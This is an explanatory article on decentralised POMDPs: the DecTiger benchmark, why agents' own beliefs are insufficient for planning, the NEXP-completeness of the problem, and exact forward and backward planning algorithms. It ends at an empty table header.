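# Decentralised planning for Dec-POMDPs: why solution methods are centralised and what planning without a full model costs

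## What a Dec-POMDP is and what can be centralised in solving one

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team of agents that share one reward. Each agent sees only its own observations and chooses only its own actions, but the reward depends on what all of them do. Daniel Bernstein and three colleagues published the model in 2002, and researchers have since applied it to problems where constant communication takes too many resources or is impossible. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes robots that clear rubbish from an office building without overloading its wireless network, and sensors that have to catch an intruder while saving battery power.

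Recent work still uses this definition. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adopts it almost unchanged, and Amato's *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it as the formal statement of the whole cooperative learning problem.

Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each agent so that together the policies maximise the team's reward. Most planning methods do this with a single program that is given a complete description of the problem. Whether a team could plan without that program or that description depends on what the problem contains.

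### From one agent to a team

The simplest relative of the Dec-POMDP is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has only one agent. At each step, the agent observes the full state s of the environment, takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier steps, and its policy can map states to actions.

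In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation o that is statistically related to the state. The agent can still act well by keeping a belief b, a probability distribution over the states, and updating it by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o: the new probability of s′ is proportional to the sum, over all possible previous states s, of b(s) · Pr(s′, o | s, a). The belief contains everything in the past that matters for the future, so the agent can again drop its history and use a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

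A Dec-POMDP has several such agents in one environment. In the version of Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, it consists of:

- a number n of agents;
- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set Aᵢ of actions for each agent i, where one choice per agent makes up a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a);
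- a reward function R(s, a), which yields one number for the whole team;
- a finite set Oᵢ of observations for each agent, where one observation per agent makes up a joint observation o;
- an observation function Pr(o | a, s′);
- a horizon T, the number of steps for which the team acts;
- an initial state distribution b₀.

The transition, observation and reward functions and b₀ make up the full model. All three functions take the joint action as input, so an agent cannot work out the consequences of its own action without some idea of what the others are doing. It never sees their actions or observations.

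An agent in a Dec-POMDP doesn't see the reward either, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent learns from the rewards it collects. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that a reward could reveal something about the hidden state, and the model should include everything an agent can find out in its observations. A planner with the full model doesn't need to observe rewards because it can calculate expected rewards in advance, but a learner without the model needs a source of rewards during training.

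The definition has no separate channel for messages either. If one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, marking is an action and seeing the mark is an observation, and the planner has to determine what the mark should mean.

### DecTiger

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) adapted a well-known single-agent puzzle into a two-agent benchmark that later authors call DecTiger. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. The two possible arrangements are the states, and each has probability one half at the start. At every step each agent chooses one of three actions: open the left door, open the right door or listen. Each agent then receives one of two observations, hearing the tiger on the left or on the right.

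What the agents hear is informative only if both listened. Each then independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85, so both hear correctly with probability 0.7225. If either agent opened a door, the tiger's position resets at random and both agents hear a random side. Neither is told about the reset, so an agent that listened while its partner opened a door cannot tell the random sound from an informative one.

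The rewards, in the first of two tables that Nair and colleagues printed, are these:

| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | +9 | −101 |

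Each agent that listens receives a reward of −1, and an agent that opens the treasure door while the other listens earns 10, so the team gets +9. The team does best when both agents open the treasure door. It does very badly when they open different doors, wherever the tiger is.

The second reward table waives the penalty when both agents open the right-hand door on the tiger. Two agents who open that door at every step without listening then earn 10 a step on average. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA*, computed optimal values of 20, 30 and 40 for this version at horizons 2, 3 and 4, so this policy is optimal at those horizons and the agents gain nothing by listening. All later DecTiger figures refer to the first table.

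### Histories, policy trees and value

An agent in a Dec-POMDP chooses actions based on its local history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its policy maps each local history to an action, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent.

If the policy is deterministic, the agent can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so we can index the policy by observations alone and draw it as a tree. The root holds the first action. Each possible observation leads to a child node that holds the next action, and so on to depth T. A DecTiger tree for horizon 3 has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so a planner can consider only such trees without losing reward.

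A joint policy also determines which joint action follows each joint history, but the agents cannot carry out most rules of that kind, because each agent must do the same thing whenever its own history is the same, whatever its partner has heard. For example, no pair of trees can carry out the sensible rule "both open the right door if at least three of our four sounds came from the left", because neither agent can count the other's sounds.

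The value of a joint policy π is the total reward that the team can expect from it:

V(π) = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) | b₀, π ], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

To compute it, fix the joint policy and work backwards from the last step. Write hₜ for the joint history at step t and π(hₜ) for the joint action that the policies select there. The value of being in state sₜ with history hₜ is the immediate reward plus the average value of whatever comes next:

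V(sₜ, hₜ) = R(sₜ, π(hₜ)) + Σ Pr(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, π(hₜ)) · V(sₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁),

where the sum covers all next states and joint observations, and the value after the final step is zero. Averaging over the initial states with the weights in b₀ then gives V(π).

DecTiger at horizon 3 is small enough to work by hand. Let both agents follow the same tree: listen twice, open the right door after two sounds from the left, open the left door after two sounds from the right, and listen a third time if the sounds disagree. The first two steps cost 2 each. At the third step each agent, independently of its partner, opens the treasure door with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, opens the tiger's door with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and listens with probability 0.255. The possible outcomes are then:

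| Third step | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

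The contributions add up to 9.19, and with the −4 from the first two steps the joint policy is worth 5.19. Szer and colleagues report the same optimal value for this horizon, and Oliehoek and Amato give this tree as an optimal one.

At horizon 2 the team's best plan is to listen twice, which loses 4 points. Opening a door after a single sound is worse. Each agent is right 85% of the time, but the two would open different doors with probability 0.255, and those disagreements alone would lose about 25 points on average. At horizon 4 the optimum is 4.80, slightly below the value at horizon 3, because the team cannot stop early and even listening has a negative reward.

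### How many joint policies there are

In principle a planner could list every joint policy, compute each value as above and keep the best. The count shows how far that gets. Suppose all n agents have |A| actions and |O| observations each. An agent has one empty observation history, |O| histories of length one, |O|² of length two, and so on up to length T − 1, which makes (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) histories in all. Its policy assigns one of |A| actions to each. With n agents the number of joint policies is therefore

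|A|^( n(|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) ).

For DecTiger this comes to 3^(2(2^T − 1)):

| Horizon | Nodes in one tree | Policies for one agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10^14 | 3.8 × 10^29 |

Each extra step squares the number of joint policies and then multiplies it by nine. These counts already include the saving from deterministic trees. If a planner kept a separate entry for every sequence of actions *and* observations, including sequences the policy itself could never produce, a single DecTiger agent at horizon 3 would have 3^43 policies, about 3 × 10^20, instead of 2,187.

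The number of hidden states does not appear in the formula. More states make each joint policy slower to evaluate, but the number of policies grows with the number of observations and actions and, above all, with the horizon. Oliehoek and Amato count about 7 × 10^187 joint policies at horizon 4 for a benchmark in which two robots push boxes, each with four actions and five observations. Good algorithms avoid most of this enumeration on particular problems, but worst-case complexity results make it unlikely that any shortcut works on every problem.

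Dividing the work might be attractive because each agent would have fewer options to search. At horizon 4 in the table, an agent that took its partner's policy as given would choose from about 14 million policies, while a program choosing both policies at once would choose from 2.1 × 10^14 pairs.

### Three things "centralised" can mean

The word "centralised" can refer to where the policies come from, to how much anyone knows about the model, or to what each agent sees while it acts. A method can be centralised in one of these respects and not in another.

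In the usual approach to solving a Dec-POMDP, one computer works out the joint policy offline and gives each agent its part, and the agents then act online on their own histories (Oliehoek, 2012, *Decentralized POMDPs*). Nair and colleagues describe this as "execution is distributed but planning is centralized". Centralised planning is a convention rather than part of the definition, since the Dec-POMDP model requires only that the agents can execute the solution locally and does not specify how it is found (Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

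Oliehoek notes that each agent could instead run the same planning algorithm in parallel. There would then be no central computer, but every agent would still be solving the whole team's problem, including its partner's policy. "Central planning" is therefore better understood as planning for the whole team at once, however many machines do the computation.

How much of the model a solver knows is separate from whether it is centralised. A solver may have the full model, with every probability written out, or only a simulator, which produces sample outcomes without giving their probabilities, or only a record of past behaviour. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses the last case. Its data contain the agents' local observations, joint actions and shared rewards, but never the true state, and the method has to estimate a model from them.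 Such a learner pools the whole team's experience in one place but starts without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

If the agents could share every observation while acting, instantly, for free and without error, they could behave as a single agent, and Amato and colleagues note that the problem would reduce to an ordinary POMDP. Amato calls learning under that assumption centralised training and execution. The following table sets out the four main approaches to solving Dec-POMDPs. Its last column is the same throughout because a Dec-POMDP solution has to work without that assumption.

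| Approach | Where the policies come from | Information about the model | What each agent sees when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | One program chooses all policies | Full model | Its own local history |
| Divided planning | The agents share out the planning | Full model, which all agents share | Its own local history |
| Independent learning | Each agent learns its own policy | Samples only | Its own local history |
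| Centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) | Joint training, usually in a simulator | Samples, plus extra information during training | Its own local history |

The extra information in the CTDE row can be considerable. *CODA* (2026), which learns from recorded data, follows the usual arrangement. During training, a critic, which estimates how good the agents' choices are, may use the global state and all agents' actions. During execution, each agent has only its local observations.

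In 2012, Banerjee, Lyle and colleagues wrote in *Sample Bounded Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized POMDPs* that existing solution techniques had two seldom acknowledged limitations, namely that "most of them are centralized and assume prior knowledge of the model". This was a fair description of the planning literature at the time. The survey by Amato and colleagues likewise reports that the vast majority of Dec-POMDP work assumed a known model. The two limitations are separate, and removing one need not remove the other. Agents can divide the planning among themselves and still depend on a full model, while a single program can learn every agent's policy from samples, as in a centralised method from 2010 that Banerjee and colleagues cite.

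The complaint about assuming a known model now applies less widely than the complaint about preparing the team centrally. Most cooperative learning methods now do without an explicit model, according to Amato, while CTDE, which has a central training phase, has become the most common arrangement. Even the alternative that Banerjee and colleagues proposed, in which agents learn in turns, requires some knowledge of the model and some coordination during learning. The agents know the number of states, actions and observations and the largest possible reward, and they signal to one another so that only one of them learns at a time.

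## Why an agent's own beliefs are not enough to plan with

A lone agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief over the hidden states, and planning for a team would be much easier if each agent in a Dec-POMDP could do the same. The lone agent loses nothing by this, because the past affects its future rewards only through the current state, and it chooses all the later actions itself. In a tiger puzzle with one agent, for example, suppose the agent hears the correct side 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. After left, left, right, the probability is again 0.85, because the right sound cancels one of the left ones. With the same number of steps to go, any given plan has the same expected reward after either history, so the agent can forget which one it heard.

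With a partner, even calculating the belief is difficult. Oliehoek points out that an agent cannot update a belief over states as it would in a POMDP, because Bayes' rule needs the joint action and the agent does not see its partner's part of it. Suppose a DecTiger agent listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times. If its partner also listened twice, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. But suppose the partner's policy is to listen once, open the right door if it hears the tiger on the left, and otherwise listen again. Given the agent's own first sound, the partner also heard left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If it did, it opened the door, which reset the tiger's position and made the agent's second sound random. Averaged over what the partner may have heard, the probability that the tiger is on the left is only 0.59.

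### One belief, three best actions

Even an agent with a correct belief needs more than that to choose an action. Suppose both DecTiger agents have listened once and have one step left. One of them heard the tiger on the left, so its belief is 0.85. The team's expected reward for each of its actions depends on what the partner's policy prescribes for the last step:

| Partner's policy | Agent opens right | Agent opens left | Agent listens |
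|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −7.5 | −84.5 | −2 |
| Open right | +9.5 | −100 | −7.5 |
| Open left | −100 | −39.5 | −84.5 |
| Open the door opposite its own sound | −12.2 | −78.3 | −7.5 |

Most of these figures are averages over the tiger's two positions. For instance, if the partner opens the right-hand door, the agent can expect a reward of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 from opening it too, and 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5 from listening.

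The last row also averages over what the partner heard. Suppose the agent opens the right-hand door. If the tiger is on the left, the partner opens the same door with probability 0.85, and otherwise they open different doors, so the expected reward is 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2. If the tiger is on the right, the expected reward is 0.15 × (−50) + 0.85 × (−100) = −92.5. Weighting these two values by the agent's belief gives 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 92.5, or about −12.2.

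The belief is 0.85 in every row, but each of the three actions is best in at least one row. If the partner always opens the left door, the agent should open it too, even though the tiger is probably behind it, because opening different doors carries an even larger penalty. In the last row, the agent knows its partner's policy exactly but still cannot tell what the partner will do, because the partner's action depends on a sound only the partner heard.

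An observation that contains no information about the state can also matter if a partner acts on it, though a lone agent could safely ignore it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe agents that have agreed to meet in one place if the sun shines and in another if it does not. Suppose both DecTiger agents could see the weather, which is random and unrelated to the tiger, and one agent's partner opens the right door in sunshine and the left door in rain. The agent's belief about the tiger is 0.85 in either weather, but it should open the same door as its partner.

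An agent can't choose a good policy just by assuming that its partner will respond sensibly. If both agents always listen at the last step, the team gets −2, and neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The same is true if both always open the right-hand door, whatever each has heard, but the team then gets −15 on average. The agents need some way to settle on the better pair of policies.

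Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, reported that nobody had yet found a compact belief representation for such teams, and in 2012 Oliehoek knew of no method for summarising an individual agent's history. A planner can instead track a larger object, the occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over hidden states and joint histories. Nair and colleagues proposed another substitute, in which an agent that knows its partner's policy keeps a belief over the state and the partner's histories. Both representations can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

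### How hard the planning problem is

Complexity theory gives a more precise measure of the difference between planning for one agent and planning for a team. It classifies yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes whether, given a model, a horizon and a number K, some joint policy has a value of at least K. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

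Three classes matter most here. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, so complete problems are the hardest in their class.

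Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000, reissued online in 2013) that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents. All three results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Dec-POMDPs are at least as hard without that assumption. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every POMDP, and the same is true of Dec-POMDPs.

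A polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs is unlikely, but nobody has ruled one out, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ. No such algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs, because P and NEXP do differ. Most theorists also believe that some problems in NEXP can't be solved in exponential time. If they are right, the hardest Dec-POMDPs take longer than that, and any exact method will probably need doubly exponential time, as listing all the joint policies does.

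### Turning a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP

The hardness proof starts from a puzzle about covering an n-by-n board with square tiles. The puzzle specifies the types of tile, which pairs may go side by side, which pairs may go one above the other, and which type must go in the top left corner. Because n is written in binary, a short description can specify a huge board. Eleven binary digits are enough for a 1,024-by-1,024 board, which has over a million squares. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is NEXP-complete.

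Bernstein and colleagues turn any puzzle of this kind into a two-agent Dec-POMDP:

1. The environment draws two squares of the board at random, one binary digit at a time. One agent sees the coordinates of the first square and the other agent sees those of the second. Neither has any choice of action yet.
2. The hidden state does not record the two squares, because that would take too many states. It records only whether they are the same square, whether the first is the top left corner, and whether the second is directly to the right of the first or directly below it. A small automaton can work this out as the digits arrive.
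3. Each agent names a type of tile for its own square.
4. The team gets 0 if the two tiles pass every check that applies and −1 if they do not. The same square must get the same tile, the corner must get the required tile, and neighbouring squares must get a permitted pair.

An agent's policy assigns a tile to every square the agent might see, so it amounts to a tiling of the whole board. If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can follow it, pass every check and earn 0. Conversely, suppose the team's expected reward is 0. No reward is positive and any two squares can come up, so the agents must pass the checks for every pair of squares. They therefore name the same tile whenever they see the same square, so they follow a single tiling, and the other checks ensure that this tiling solves the puzzle. The team can thus earn 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

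For the 1,024 by 1,024 board, the environment draws 40 digits, and each agent's policy has to cover 1,048,576 squares. Doubling the board's side adds only four digits but quadruples the number of squares.

A single agent that saw both squares would have a much easier task. If the squares were neighbours, it could name any permitted pair of tiles, regardless of what it would have named for other squares. The two agents can't do this because neither knows where the other's square is. As in DecTiger, each has to act well across everything its partner might have seen.

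Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in the 2002 journal version of the paper that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose observations together always determine the state, a case known as a decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP). The hardness therefore doesn't depend on hiding part of the state from both agents, as this construction does. In their longer construction, the agents name their tiles first and then repeat their coordinates back, so the process can work out how the squares are related without storing the coordinates in full. The process keeps one digit from each agent's coordinates to check against. An agent doesn't know which digit, so it has to repeat them all correctly to be sure of avoiding a penalty.

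### Why settling for a good policy does not help

Accepting a nearly optimal joint policy might avoid the problem, and the tiling construction does not rule this out. Suppose both agents follow the same tiling of the 1,024-by-1,024 board, and it breaks the rules for only one pair of neighbouring squares. The environment has a 1 in 2^40 chance of drawing that pair in the order that triggers the check, so the expected loss is about 10^−12. A planner that tolerated an error of a millionth of a point would accept this policy whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

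Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, used a different approach to find complexity bounds that also hold for approximate solutions. They represented teams of agents as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a checker questions several provers who cannot confer. A false claim fails the check with substantial probability whatever the provers answer, so the gap between success and failure is much larger than the tiny gap with the tiles. Oliehoek reports that, for Dec-POMDPs, finding a joint policy within ε of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. This result applies to methods that guarantee the error on every problem, so a heuristic without such a guarantee may still find good policies for many problems.

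### Restrictions that make the problem easier

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, which first appeared in 2002, and Goldman and Zilberstein worked out how the complexity changes when the agents can communicate or when the problem has a special structure:

| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Free communication | PSPACE-complete |
| Free communication in a Dec-MDP with independent observations | P-complete |
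| Dec-MDP with a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |

If agents can communicate instantly, reliably and without penalty, the problem reduces to a POMDP, or to an MDP if their pooled observations determine the state. If messages carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as it was without communication, because the penalty may be so high that sending a message is never worthwhile.

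Independence is the more interesting restriction because it works without any communication. Goldman and Zilberstein's example has two robots that try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. The state consists of two parts, s₁ and s₂, one for each robot, and neither robot can affect the other's part:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

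The observations are also independent, since what a robot sees depends only on its own position and action. The transitions would no longer be independent if both robots could push the same obstacle, nor would the observations if one robot could shine a light where the other was looking. DecTiger lacks this structure because both agents listen for the same tiger and either can reset its position.

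In a Dec-MDP with both kinds of independence, an agent only needs to remember its current part of the state and the time. It sees its own part exactly, so earlier observations add nothing to what it knows about that part. They also contain no information about its partner, because the two move independently. This makes policies much smaller. A robot with ten possible positions and ten steps to plan for needs a table of 100 entries, whereas a policy based on full histories with ten possible observations would need about 1.1 billion.

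The problem is then NP-complete: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one that quickly in every case. It remains difficult because the reward still depends on both robots, as in the DecTiger table, so the best policy for one depends on the other's policy. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence also lowers the complexity when the combined observations do not determine the state.

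Goals make planning easier only when the agents are also independent. In a goal-oriented problem, every action has a cost, and the team gets a bonus if it ends in a goal state. Without independence, the problem is as hard as before, because the tiling construction still works if passing the checks leads to a goal state. But if two independent robots have a single meeting point and every move has the same cost, each can plan its own best route there as if it were alone.

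When there are several meeting points, a robot that has been unlucky on its way to one might do better to head for another, but its partner would not know about the change. If changing plans in this way never helps, the problem is still P-complete, because the robots can plan for each meeting point separately and choose the best plan.

### What hardness implies for the choice of method

These results are about the problem itself, so they apply to every solution method. Bernstein and colleagues assumed central planning with a full model, and the worst cases are intractable even then. Sharing the work among the agents cannot make these cases tractable, because one computer can simulate a modest number of others by doing their work in turn.

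Learning from samples does not avoid the computational difficulty of planning either. If a group of agents could always learn a nearly optimal joint policy quickly from a simulator, a planner with the full model could use the model as a simulator, run the learning agents in it and take the policy they learned. This would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NEXP, which complexity theorists consider extremely implausible.

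Worst-case hardness is therefore no reason to prefer central planning to the alternatives. It also does not determine which method works best on ordinary problems, many of which are far easier. The DecTiger example is more relevant to that choice because it shows that an agent cannot choose its best action without some idea of its partner's policy, so every method needs a way to coordinate the agents' policies.

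A single program that chooses all the policies is one way to do this, and it is often practical. Goldman and Zilberstein observe that cooperative agents that cannot share information while acting can usually share it beforehand. The agents could also exchange policies then and divide the planning among themselves.

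## The case for central planning: searching joint policies with a known model

A team's policies have to work together, and a program that chooses all of them can check directly whether they do. Two DecTiger agents that always open the right-hand door at the last step cannot improve by changing one policy at a time, but a program that evaluates whole joint policies can compare the value of that pair, −15, with the −2 for both listening. It can also set conventions, such as what a mark on a blackboard means, because it chooses both agents' policies.

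Central planning is also consistent with the problem's limits on communication, which apply only while the agents act. A team with a model and time to prepare would gain nothing by withholding part of the problem from its planner. An exact planner also proves that no joint policy is better than the one it found.

Even so, the program can't plan for each joint history separately, because an agent must take the same action whenever its own history is the same. Oliehoek concludes that a planner must choose actions for all the joint histories at a given step together. Exact methods do this either forwards from the first step or backwards from the last.

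### Building policies forwards

A decision rule assigns an action to each local history that an agent might have at one particular step, and a joint decision rule contains one such rule per agent. Multi-agent A*, the algorithm of Szer and colleagues, builds joint policies by adding one joint decision rule at a time:

1. Start a list that contains only the empty joint policy.
2. Take the unfinished joint policy with the highest estimated value off the list.
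3. Extend it with every possible joint decision rule for the next step, and estimate the value of each result.
4. If the results are complete joint policies, calculate their exact values and remember the best one so far. Otherwise add them to the list.
5. Delete every unfinished policy whose estimate is no higher than the best exact value, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

The estimate for a joint policy φ that covers the first t steps is

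V̂(φ) = (expected reward over the first t steps) + H(φ),

where H is an optimistic figure for the remaining steps. H must never be lower than what the best continuation would earn. If an unfinished policy has an estimate of 3 and the program already has a complete policy worth 4, no continuation of the unfinished one can win, and the program can safely delete it.

Optimistic estimates of the best achievable reward come from easier versions of the problem in which the agents have more information. Extra information can't reduce that reward, because the agents could ignore it. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) describes three such versions. The first, which gives the loosest bound, lets a single controller see the true state and choose every agent's actions, which turns the problem into an MDP. The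 second, the pooled-information bound, treats the problem as a POMDP. In the third, each agent learns what the others observed one step late.

In DecTiger at horizon 2, the program first estimates the nine possible joint actions for the first step:

| First joint action | How many | Expected reward now | Estimate if the state is visible | Estimate if observations are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
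| Both listen | 1 | −2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 5 | −17 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | 4 | −46 | −26 | −48 |
| They open different doors | 2 | −100 | −80 | −102 |

At the second step, a team that could see the tiger would always earn 20. If the agents could instead pool their sounds, they would open a door only when the two sounds agreed, which earns 12.8 on average if both agents listened at the first step. If either agent opened a door at the first step, the sounds give no information about where the tiger is, so the pooled team does best to listen, for a reward of −2.

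"Both listen" has the highest estimate in both columns, so the program extends it first. Each agent can respond to its two sounds in 3² = 9 ways, which gives 81 complete joint policies. The best of them, always listening, is worth −4. With the pooled estimates, the other eight first actions all fall below −4, so the program deletes them and stops after evaluating 81 of the 729 joint policies. With the visible-state estimates, it must also extend the two first actions estimated at 5, and it evaluates 243 joint policies in total.

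The gap between the estimates and the truth grows quickly with the horizon:

| Horizon | Optimal value | Pooled-information bound | Fully observable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.00 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.0 | 60 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 22.7 | 80 |
| 5 | 7.03 | 26.8 | 100 |
| 6 | 10.38 | 35.1 | 120 |
| 8 | 12.22 | 47.7 | 160 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 60.5 | 200 |
| 15 | 25.95 | 92.7 | 300 |

The optimal values up to horizon 6 come from Oliehoek and colleagues. Those for longer horizons come from *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024), which reports policies whose values match proven upper bounds to two decimal places.

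At horizon 10, the pooled-information bound is about four times the optimum. Bounds this loose leave many hopeless policies in the search. The bound that assumes delayed messages is tighter. At horizon 2 it is exactly −4, because the message arrives too late to use, and at horizon 3 it is 8.8. It also takes more computation, and the memory needed to store either of the two tighter bounds can grow exponentially with the horizon.

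### Building policies backwards

Dynamic programming starts at the last step, where a policy tree is a single action, so each DecTiger agent begins with three trees. The algorithm then builds every two-step tree by choosing a first action and attaching one of the existing trees to each of the two sounds, which makes 3 × 3² = 27 trees per agent. To compare them, it stores the value of every pair of trees from each of the two states, or 27 × 27 × 2 = 1,458 numbers.

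Next it removes dominated trees. A tree is dominated if, for every probability distribution over the hidden state and the partner's trees, the agent has some other tree that does at least as well. Removing one agent's tree can make some of its partner's trees dominated, so the program alternates between the agents until it can't remove any more trees.

In DecTiger, 12 of each agent's 27 trees are dominated. In all 12, the agent opens a door first and then takes a different action for each of the two possible sounds. The sound is random once a door has opened, so the agent would do at least as well by ignoring it and always taking the better of the two actions.

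Some of the 15 trees that remain look absurd. In one, the agent listens and then opens the door the tiger's sound came from. If the partner has the same tree, this is the agent's best response, because opening different doors is even worse than both opening the tiger's door. The program can't yet rule out such a partner, so it has to keep the tree.

At horizon 2 the program can finish by evaluating the remaining 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of trees from the initial state distribution and keeping the best. For horizon 3 it attaches the surviving trees to new first actions, which gives 3 × 15² = 675 trees per agent instead of 2,187. But the table of values then has 675 × 675 × 2 = 911,250 entries. According to Oliehoek, dynamic programming runs out of memory well before time.

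Forward search uses the initial state distribution from the start, so it considers only situations that its partial policies can produce, but it must estimate the value of the remaining steps. Dynamic programming computes the exact value of every tree it keeps. Some of those trees may be for situations that never arise, but the final set contains an optimal joint policy for any initial distribution.

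Several variants give up this generality to run faster. Point-based dynamic programming keeps only trees that are best in some situation the team could reach. Memory-bounded dynamic programming keeps a fixed number of trees per agent at every step. With three trees per agent, each DecTiger step produces 27 new candidates however long the horizon is. This method may discard a tree that is part of the optimal joint policy, so the quality of its answer is not guaranteed.

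### Merging histories and postponing extensions

Forward search can also run out of memory. At horizon 4, each of the two DecTiger agents has eight possible observation histories before the last step, so every unfinished joint policy at that point has 3^16, or about 43 million, possible extensions. Seuken and Zilberstein therefore argued that multi-agent A* could solve problems at most one step longer than complete enumeration could. Oliehoek and colleagues overcame this limit on many benchmarks with two techniques that preserve optimality.

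The first technique, clustering, merges local histories that an agent never needs to tell apart. Two histories h and h′ of one agent qualify if

Pr(s, k | h) = Pr(s, k | h′)

for every state s and every joint history k of the other agents. This is a stricter test than the one for a lone agent, which only needs the two histories to give the same belief about the state. It is sufficient because the other agents' future actions depend on their own histories. If h and h′ give the same probabilities for those histories and for the state, every plan has the same expected reward after either of them, whatever the others' policies turn out to be.

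Suppose both DecTiger agents have listened twice. If an agent heard left once and right once, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the order of the sounds doesn't affect the probability of any of the partner's four possible histories. Merging the two orders into one history leaves three histories per agent instead of four and reduces the number of joint decision rules for the third step from 6,561 to 729.

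Merged histories also stay equivalent if the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation after each. The program can thus extend the merged groups from the previous step without ever listing all the histories.

How much clustering helps depends on the problem. In the recycling robots benchmark, it leaves at most four joint histories to distinguish at any step. In the broadcast channel benchmark, where two agents must avoid transmitting at the same time, it merges all the histories at each step into one. In the firefighting benchmark, it merges nothing at horizons up to 5.

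The second technique, incremental expansion, helps even when few histories merge. The program generates only the most promising extension of an unfinished policy, then puts the policy back on the list with that extension's estimate. No other extension can have a higher estimate, so the program can ignore the rest until the policy returns to the top of the list. To find the best extension without listing them all, it runs a second A* search inside the first.

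On DecTiger at horizon 4, the plain search took 563 seconds, clustering cut this to 0.27 seconds, and clustering with incremental expansion took at most 0.01 seconds. At horizon 5, the plain search ran out of memory, clustering alone took 21 seconds, and the combination took 0.02 seconds. Only the combination solved horizon 6, in 46 seconds, and it failed to finish horizon 7 within an hour. On the firefighting problem at horizon 4, clustering barely improved on the plain search's 1,002 seconds, but adding incremental expansion cut the time to one second. These times exclude computing the optimistic bounds, which took from under a second to several hours.

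The table below shows the longest horizons that Oliehoek and colleagues solved using at most an hour of search and two gigabytes of memory. The last column shows the longest horizon at which the best policy value and the best upper bound that Koops and colleagues report agree to the precision given.

| Benchmark (two agents) | States | Plain search | With both techniques | Policy value and bound agree (2024) |
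|---|---|---|---|---|
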